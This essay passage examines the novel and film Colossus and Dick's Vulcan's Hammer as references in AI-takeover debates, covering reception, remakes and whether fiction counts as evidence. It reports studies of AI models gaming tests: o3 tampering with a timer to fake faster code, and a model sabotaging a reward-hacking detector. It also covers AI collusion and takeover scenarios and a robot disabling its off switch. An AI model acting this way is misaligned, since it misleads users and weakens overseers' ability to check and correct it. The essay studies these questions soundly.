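Wiener worried that a machine would not know what people really wanted. Language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, have made this less likely in everyday use. A chatbot asked to get rid of the weeds in a garden will give advice that assumes the garden should survive. But there is good evidence that some models understand a request and still do not act on it.

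In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking". Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. METR gave models programming and research tasks that a computer marks automatically. In one, the model had to make a program run faster, and OpenAI's o3 tampered with the timing so that the program appeared fast. METR found reward hacking in 8 of o3's 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a general set of tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks. It suggested that the gap might arise because the research tasks let the model see how the scoring works.

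METR then asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour followed the user's intentions. It asked ten times, and o3 answered no every time.

This rules out simple misunderstanding as the explanation for o3's behaviour, which does not look much like literal goal pursuit either. The user asked for a faster program, and breaking the timer does not make a program faster. The model went against both the wording and the meaning of the request to get a high score, presumably because training had rewarded it for high scores. If Colossus behaved like o3, it would remove wars from the records instead of enslaving people to prevent them. It could do this easily because it controls the sensors.

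METR's result is weak evidence about takeover, because cheating on a timer needs no power over anybody, and a system that can raise its score that easily has less need to conquer the world to do so. The runs were also short tasks on isolated computers, with no standing mandate and no people to coerce. The rates apply to one model on particular tests, and later models may do better or worse.

In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about some ways of cheating on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success, then trained it on real programming exercises where they knew these tricks would work. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same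 point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of quite different kinds of behaviour. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time.

Nobody had trained the model to commit sabotage, so this is a small, real example of a machine picking up a tendency its makers did not give it. That is closer to the ambitious Colossus described in SF Encyclopedia than to the obedient one. However, the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, and the model sabotaged a piece of code with no plan to take power. Their most useful finding was that when they told the model during training that cheating on these exercises was acceptable, it cheated just as often, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear.

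## How the stories came to be cited in arguments about AI takeover

For about thirty years after 1970, people who discussed AI rarely mentioned Colossus or Vulcan 3, partly because few people had seen the film and fewer had read Dick's novel. They now bring up Colossus more and more often, and Vulcan 3 very occasionally, though people can understand a robot that waits for permission or a model that tampers with its own timer without a film.

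### The film's release

Universal had trouble deciding what to call Sargent's film. TCM lists two working titles, *Colossus 1980* and *The Day the World Changed Hands*. The studio then chose *The Forbin Project*, to avoid confusion with the Hercules films starring the bodybuilder Steve Reeves. It opened without publicity at a single New York cinema in early May 1970, as a test, and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, put the computer's name, Colossus, back in the title for Los Angeles in August, and in October tried 37 screens around New York, which brought in about $150,000. The film, which had a budget of $2 million, took $308,828 at the cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. Writers usually give that figure as its total takings, but the full sum was probably somewhat higher.

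Pynadath's *Evil AI @ The Movies* explains the slow start differently. It claims that Universal made the film before *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out and held it back because it was so grim, until the success of *2001* changed the studio's mind. This claim needs better support, because the same page says the films were released a year apart when the gap was two years.

The film's advertising promised an age "where peace is compulsory, freedom is forbidden", according to the typography website Fonts In Use. *Variety* reported in May 1970 that the studio was selling the film as "science-fact". The idea that the film foretells something real therefore goes back to the studio's original marketing.

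Critics mostly liked the film without taking it as a forecast. Vincent Canby wrote in the *New York Times* that it was no *Dr. Strangelove* but was "full of surprising moments of humor and intelligence", and he recommended it to anyone who wanted to go to a movie with nothing special in mind. When Film Forum, a New York repertory cinema, showed the film again, it printed only the compliment, next to a programme note that calls the film's insights astonishing today. Tom Milne of *Time Out* thought the script lost its nerve after an excellent beginning. The American critic Danny Peary compared the film with *2001*, and Film Fanatic quotes his view that in both stories "man must regain his human nature before challenging the computer".

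Science fiction fans kept up interest in the film. In 1971 they nominated it for the Hugo Award for best dramatic presentation, but voters gave no award in that category. The Canadian broadcaster CBC adapted the novel for radio in 1972. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked the film second among those of the previous decade, behind *The Exorcist*. But people who wanted to see it had to wait for a television showing or, from 1988, buy a $59.99 videotape. Universal's 2004 DVD cropped the picture, and a restored widescreen disc did not come out until 2018. TCM's film festival says the film developed a cult following as technology advanced. That is plausible, but the discs must have helped too.

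### The remake and the Vulcan film

Universal announced a remake in 2007 as a possible project for the director Ron Howard, and Will Smith joined as the star in 2010. By 2013 a third screenwriter, Ed Solomon, was working on the script. ComicBook.com's *You Probably Haven't Seen This 1970s Sci-Fi Masterpiece* (2026) found no news of the project since then and suggested that a remake would now seem outdated by the time filming finished.

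According to a 2010 report, the remake would have been a modern *Frankenstein* in which the first sentient computer gives a misunderstood genius worldwide power. In Jones's novel and Sargent's film, by contrast, Forbin loses power over everything, including his privacy in the bathroom. The remake would have been closer to the danger Norbert Wiener described in the 1950s, when he worried about the people who control the machine.

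Jason Rothenberg, who wrote the first script for the remake, went on to run the television series *The 100*. In its third season (2016), viewers learn that an artificial intelligence started a nuclear war because it concluded that there were too many people. The two-part finale is titled "Perverse Instantiation", Nick Bostrom's term for literal goal pursuit in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By then, television writers were borrowing from the AI-risk literature as well as the other way around.

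Dick's novel has not reached the screen either. On 8 November 2021 three production companies, one run by Dick's daughter Isa Dick Hackett, announced a film of *Vulcan's Hammer* to be directed by Francis Lawrence, who had directed several *Hunger Games* films. According to TheWrap, seventy nations in the film unite after a war and let an AI called Vulcan run the world, with its algorithms deciding policy. Then somebody attacks Vulcan and murders an agent, and William Barris has to find out who is responsible.

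That summary mentions only one Vulcan system and leaves out the Healers. In the novel, the newer computer turns out to have attacked the older one, so a film with only one computer would need another culprit. But the companies may have been keeping the ending secret.

The film of *Vulcan's Hammer* had no writer when it was announced (Sci-Fi Bulletin, *Lawrence adapting Dick's Vulcan's Hammer*, 2021). Renner's film database entry, *Vulcan's Hammer Movie Cast, Plot and Everything to Know* (2021), lists its status as "Development" and has not changed since 14 November 2021. Lawrence has since made other films, and World of Reel expects his next to be a video game adaptation (*Netflix's 'BioShock' Movie, Directed by Francis Lawrence, Eyeing 2027 Shoot*). *Vulcan's Hammer* seems to be neither cancelled nor in production.

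The novel's reputation has hardly changed. Gizmodo's report on the announcement, *Vulcan's Hammer, Philip K. Dick's 1960 Tale of AI Gone Wild*, said it was not among Dick's best-known titles but called its story "eerily prescient". Another ComicBook.com article, *3 Great Philip K. Dick Sci-Fi Books That Still Need a Movie*, picks *Ubik*, *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*. The Lawrence announcement can't explain the omission of *Vulcan's Hammer*, because the list includes *Palmer Eldritch*, which Netflix optioned in 2023.

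### A researcher's jokes and a comparison with Bostrom

Steve Fehlinger was among the first to treat Colossus as a guide to real AI. In a 2001 mailing-list post, he took the film as an early description of the Singularity. David Pynadath followed in October 2007 with the second of his notes on evil AI in films. He worked at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which the US Army helped to found and has funded ever since. That background is relevant to his advice that an ambitious computer should seek sponsors who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself". He also asks why the Air Force would pay for a machine that puts the whole military out of work.

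Pynadath arranges his jokes under the headings of a research field. He says the key to Colossus's success is finding similar systems and cooperating with them. He notes that Guardian, unlike Colossus, has a decentralised design, so the two need a common language before they can cooperate. Researchers who study systems made of many programs face the same problem. He is less careful when quoting dialogue. In his version, Colossus asks how many times a week Forbin requires "a woman", whereas TCM quotes the line as "How many nights a week do you require sex?"

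A small slip like that does no harm, but writers also give different versions of the line they quote most. Strange Horizons has "The object to construct me is to prevent war", which differs from Pynadath's wording and the RetroZap transcript. All three keep "prevent war", and writers then treat these words as the machine's program. A review on a University of Sydney website, *Colossus (1970)* (2022), states without qualification that the imperative of its code is "to prevent war", though no character in the film ever reads out the code.

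*The Movie Colossus, the Book Super-intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 post on the Dodecahedron Books blog, compares the film point by point with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls a machine's rise from roughly human ability to something far greater a fast takeoff if it happens within minutes, hours or days. The blogger finds a fast takeoff in the film because Colossus seems to go from self-awareness to dominance in a few weeks at most.

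Bostrom measures how long the machine takes to become superhuman, while the blogger measures how long it takes to rule. The film still supports the comparison, since Colossus and Guardian go from the multiplication table to unknown mathematics in less than an hour. Taking over is slower because Colossus has to deal with people, who hold meetings and replace the missile triggers one by one.

The other comparisons are looser. Bostrom writes about giving a superintelligence good motives by starting with a mind that already has them, such as a copy of a human brain, and making it more intelligent. The blogger connects this to an early scene in which Forbin's team tell Colossus to obey the President. But Colossus's makers wrote its aims from scratch, which is a separate method that Bostrom discusses and considers very difficult.

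Bostrom also discusses "stunting", which means limiting a machine's intelligence or the information it receives. The blogger's example is the programmers' attempt to overload Colossus, but this is an attack on a machine that already has all the information it wants. A much better example is Jason Dill in Dick's novel, who keeps information about the Healers from Vulcan 3 for years. Bostrom warns that stunting may fail because a sufficiently clever mind could learn a good deal about its makers just from studying its own design. Vulcan 3 gets round Dill's restriction in much the same way, by learning about him from what is missing in his reports. Hardly anyone writing about AI risk seems to have noticed this parallel, and Kanjing He's 2025 article is a rare scholarly treatment of the novel as a story about AI.

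### What the best-known books use instead

The influential arguments about AI takeover do not depend on Jones's or Dick's stories. Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. Bostrom's most famous example is a factory AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a robot that is told to fetch coffee and disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wrote their own takeover story, about an AI named Sable.

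Examples such as the paperclip factory deliberately have no plot and hardly any setting, so nobody can object that the factory would have had better security. A writer who uses Colossus has to defend details of the story such as Forbin's blunders, the Soviet Union and the tape drives. Researchers who wanted colleagues to take the subject seriously also had good reason not to remind them of science fiction.

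"Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality" (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys about 300 works and identifies four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. In one pair, people hope that AI will give them dominance over their enemies and fear that it will rise against them. Jones's novel *Colossus* closely fits this pair, since the President expects the machine to finish the Cold War and loses his country to it. *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards's history of computers in the Cold War, is named for a way of thinking in which every action feeds back into one central struggle and people hope to control all of it with computers. Colossus, which receives the world's data inside a sealed mountain, closely resembles this closed world.

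Scholars can also read the film as a story about networks. A media history hosted by the University of Southern California notes that the film opened a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and treats it as an early sign of anxiety about linking "electronic brains". The film does reflect that anxiety, but the ARPANET connection came too late to inspire the plot, because Jones had already linked the two computers in his 1966 novel.

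### Two machines that collude

In 2025 a reader of an online article about films that illustrate misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from its makers') suggested adding *Colossus*. The article's writer asked whether it showed anything the other films did not. The reader suggested collusion between AIs, and the writer drafted a paragraph and asked whether that was what the reader meant. In the draft, Colossus and Guardian discuss their shared position as controllers of their countries' nuclear weapons and so decide to take over, talking too fast for their makers to see the conspiracy forming.

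The film is a useful example of collusion because most examples in this literature have a single machine. But nobody in the film can follow the two computers' conversation past its early stages, so nobody knows what they discuss or when they decide anything. Colossus may have meant to take over before it asked for the link. The makers do become alarmed and cut the line, but by then the machines can punish them for it.

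The film also makes collusion easier than it might be. If Colossus had to defend America and Guardian the Soviet Union, each would have to worry in a crisis that the other might fire first, and the blogger who compared the film with Bostrom thinks people were lucky that neither chose a first strike. To merge, the machines would have to trust each other and agree on how much each country's safety counted. If both only want to prevent war, they have nothing to negotiate, because whichever ends up in charge will do what the other wants. In the film they merge without visible bargaining, which fits a shared aim of preventing war much better than two national aims.

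In October 2025 the blog The Illusion of Depth (2025) introduced a screening of the film by discussing *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast of how AI might develop that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that April. The blogger's first thought on reading it was "Hang on; I've seen this movie." In one of the forecast's two endings, American and Chinese AI systems secretly strike a deal and persuade their governments to let them design a joint successor that is supposed to enforce peace. The story strongly resembles the film up to that point, but the successor then kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon, which Colossus never wants to do.

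The blogger offers two explanations: either the dangers are real and writers have been describing them for decades, or AI researchers grew up on the same films as everyone else. If Kokotajlo's group had worked out the merger purely from the incentives of two rival systems, without ever meeting the idea in fiction, its appearance in a 1966 novel would suggest that the idea comes naturally to people who think the situation through. If they took it from a film, the resemblance is much weaker evidence, because they didn't reach the idea independently. Most likely both played a part, and no one can now tell how much each contributed.

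Stories may influence AI systems as well as researchers. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard, Samuel Ratnam and colleagues trained modest-sized language models on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models choose misaligned answers more often, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. The researchers wrote these documents for the experiment, so the result does not show how a few thrillers affect a commercial model trained on billions of pages.

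### Newspapers and blogs in 2026

By 2026 most people citing the film were not researchers, and their attention had shifted from the machine to its builders and admirers. Mary O'Keefe, a columnist in southern California, watched the film in April on a reader's advice. In *Weather Watch*, she compares Forbin's team with today's AI leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who promise great benefits and also warn of what might go wrong. The comparison fits Jones's novel better than the film, because Forbin warns the President in the novel before the machine is switched on, while on the platform in the film he shows only confidence.

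In *AI*, a letter to the *Arizona Daily Star*, Joubert recalls seeing the film at a drive-in just after she finished computer programming school. She asks how a fiction writer could have seen a problem with AI that programmers and scientists did not. On his blog, John W. Little praises the film for exploring alignment, the problem of matching a machine's aims to those of its makers, decades before it became central to AI safety.

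Scientists warned about machines taking control before D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 about putting the wrong purpose into a machine that nobody can stop, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Jones added a plot with a president and a deadline, which gave readers a reason to care.

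*We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* (2026), on the blog Thanks for that, Jim, suggests that the film might turn out to be "the most prophetic film ever made". It retells the film as the story of a smug "tech bro" who persuades a weak president to hand over the nation's defences, though in Jones's novel Forbin has doubts and the President brushes them aside. The blog also says that Forbin uses the crisis to coerce an employee into sex. In the film the affair starts as a cover for passing messages, but Forbin is Markham's boss and tells her that the fate of the world depends on it, so a viewer in 2026 has some reason to be uneasy.

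Hill's *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic ‘70s Thriller*, written for the film's fifty-fifth anniversary, connects it with a sentence attributed to a 1979 IBM training document, which says that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Hill wonders whether science fiction inspired the sentence, but offers no evidence that it did. The principle does fit the film's President, who borrows Truman's "The buck stops here" to hand responsibility to Colossus, after which no official can answer for a war.

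CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2 December 2026) gave the film its most detailed treatment of the year. Keith Roysdon connects the film with Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and posted in September that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Roysdon also points out a boy who appears for a few seconds in a white T-shirt with the Colossus logo, as crowds gather to hear the voice of World Control. He takes the boy for a fan of the machine's plan to rule and reflects that somebody must be making and selling the shirts.

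It is a good detail, but the boy probably doesn't know the plan. Both governments hide the missile exchange until the broadcast, and the public has heard only that Colossus keeps the country safe. He is wearing the shirt of a popular defence project. That arguably makes the shot more useful to anyone worried about AI today, because the enthusiasm comes before the bad news and doesn't require anybody to want a dictator.

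Roysdon calls the film a faithful adaptation, which is fair for the order of events. But a reader who relied on the film would miss the destruction of Los Angeles, the Soviet spy on Forbin's staff and the question mark after the last "Never". That question mark is the part of Jones's ending closest to Roysdon's theme.

### Why a story is not evidence

Yudkowsky set out the main objection to citing such stories long before he wrote about Sable. His essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (October 2007) describes how people answered him with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he brought up advanced AI. He complained that they treated the films as real cases to learn from. A machine in a film rebels because a writer wanted a rebellion, not because of anything that would cause one in the real world. "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you," he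 wrote. He thought this harmed even people who reject a film, because they discuss how the future will differ from *The Terminator* instead of starting from what they know.

According to this objection, Jones would almost certainly have written his novel even if AI takeover were impossible, since he needed a thriller and it didn't have to be true. The novel is therefore about equally likely to exist whether or not the danger is real, so its existence should not change a reader's estimate of the risk. Somebody who starts at 10 per cent should stay there. Even if Jones's time in the navy made him slightly more likely to write the book if the danger is real, say by a factor of 1.1, the estimate would rise only to about 10.9 per cent.

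Another problem with calling these stories prophetic is that people choose the stories after the fact. Writers of the period also imagined flying machines that shock murderers, as in Sheckley's "Watchbird", and household androids that forbid anything dangerous. If today's troubles had come from police drones, someone would now be calling "Watchbird" prophetic.

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. For Jones's plot to happen, a government has to give a machine irrevocable control of its missiles, a rival has to do the same at about the same time, the machines have to find each other, somebody has to link them, their aims have to be compatible, and the sabotage has to fail. Even if each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be one in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. Someone who has just watched the film will probably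 guess higher, because it shows every step happening.

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom described a related bias, which he called good-story bias. People's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, and films need conflict and survivors, so people underrate futures that would make a dull plot. His example was that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct without being replaced. Colossus spares Forbin because it has uses for him, but Jones also needed someone for it to talk to. If the danger from AI is real, an actual takeover may leave no one alive to defy the machine, as Forbin does when he says "Never!"

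A story can show how something might happen without showing that it is likely, and it does this best as a counterexample. The President in the film claims that a machine without fear, hate or envy will not do anything terrible. Colossus has none of these feelings and kills thousands. Because the President's claim covers every such machine, one coherent case is enough to refute it, even if nobody believes the story will come true.

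Thomas Schelling used a novel in this way in a 1960 article, where he recommended Peter George's *Red Alert*, the thriller on which Kubrick later based *Dr. Strangelove*. To have a nuclear war start by accident in his plot, George had to find a way past one safeguard after another, so readers could see which safeguards mattered and what it would take to defeat them. Jones's chapters on the missing off switch and the warhead crews can help readers in a similar way.

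This reply has a limit, because a story is a counterexample only if it is coherent, and authors can hide the gaps. Jones and Sargent never explain how Colossus works out that Guardian exists, and the film gives no cause for Colossus's sudden gain in speed. Readers have to ask a computer scientist whether such things are possible. It is better to state the mechanism plainly outside the story and test it there, as Omohundro did when he explained why a chess robot would resist being switched off. The story is a helpful illustration if the mechanism holds up, and otherwise it shouldn't persuade anyone.

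### The engineering objection

Cliff Potts accepts that *Colossus* is an excellent story but argues that its engineering doesn't work. His article *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses*, published in WPS News on 21 October 2026, begins with an acquaintance's suggestion that somebody could defeat Colossus by pouring a glass of water into its cooling equipment. Potts concedes that this wouldn't work against the fortress in the film, but he thinks the joke illustrates a fair point, that computers depend on power, cooling, spare parts, communications and very complicated chip factories.

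His stronger example is Skynet, from *Terminator 3* (2003), which spreads itself across many computers and then starts a worldwide nuclear war. The war destroys the power stations and networks those computers need, before Skynet has factories of its own. He calls this "a rather remarkable planning error". He concludes that anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how the machine gets energy, materials and equipment, and that calling it superintelligent does not explain this.

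The objection mostly doesn't apply to Colossus, which has its own reactor and leaves the world's industry standing. It can't make spare parts, so it has people make them, and when it wants a larger computer it tells them to build one. Potts himself writes that an AI might not need independent infrastructure if it could persuade, deceive or coerce people into maintaining its systems. He finds that possibility, which is the plot of the film he is criticising, more interesting than an electronic god.

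Colossus's dependence on human workers does limit what it can do, though. It can destroy a city to make an example, but not so many that nobody is left to run the factories. Its subjects might in theory exploit this by all refusing to work at once. In practice, each city would have to trust the others to hold out while missiles were falling on it, and Colossus listens to the telephone lines they would need to organize the strike.

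An older complaint is that the people behave implausibly. A reviewer at Moria, a website about science fiction and horror films, finds it almost impossible to believe that the military would hand everything to an untested machine that its creator can't even unplug, and suggests that Forbin would be the villain in a modern version. "Untested" is too strong for Jones's novel, where the staff test Colossus at length, though Colossus makes the final check itself. The rest of the complaint is fair, and Potts likewise decides that the real question about the film is "why human beings gave a computer authority they could not safely revoke."

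Neither the vividness of a story nor its implausibility shows how likely people are to lose control of a machine. If the exact events of *Colossus* had a 1.6 per cent chance of happening, that would be a reason not to expect them. But if there were forty equally unlikely ways to lose control, no two of which could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen would be 64 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many such ways there are or how likely each one is. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, or to prove it, has to estimate those numbers from evidence about real systems, and faults in Skynet's planning don't help with that.
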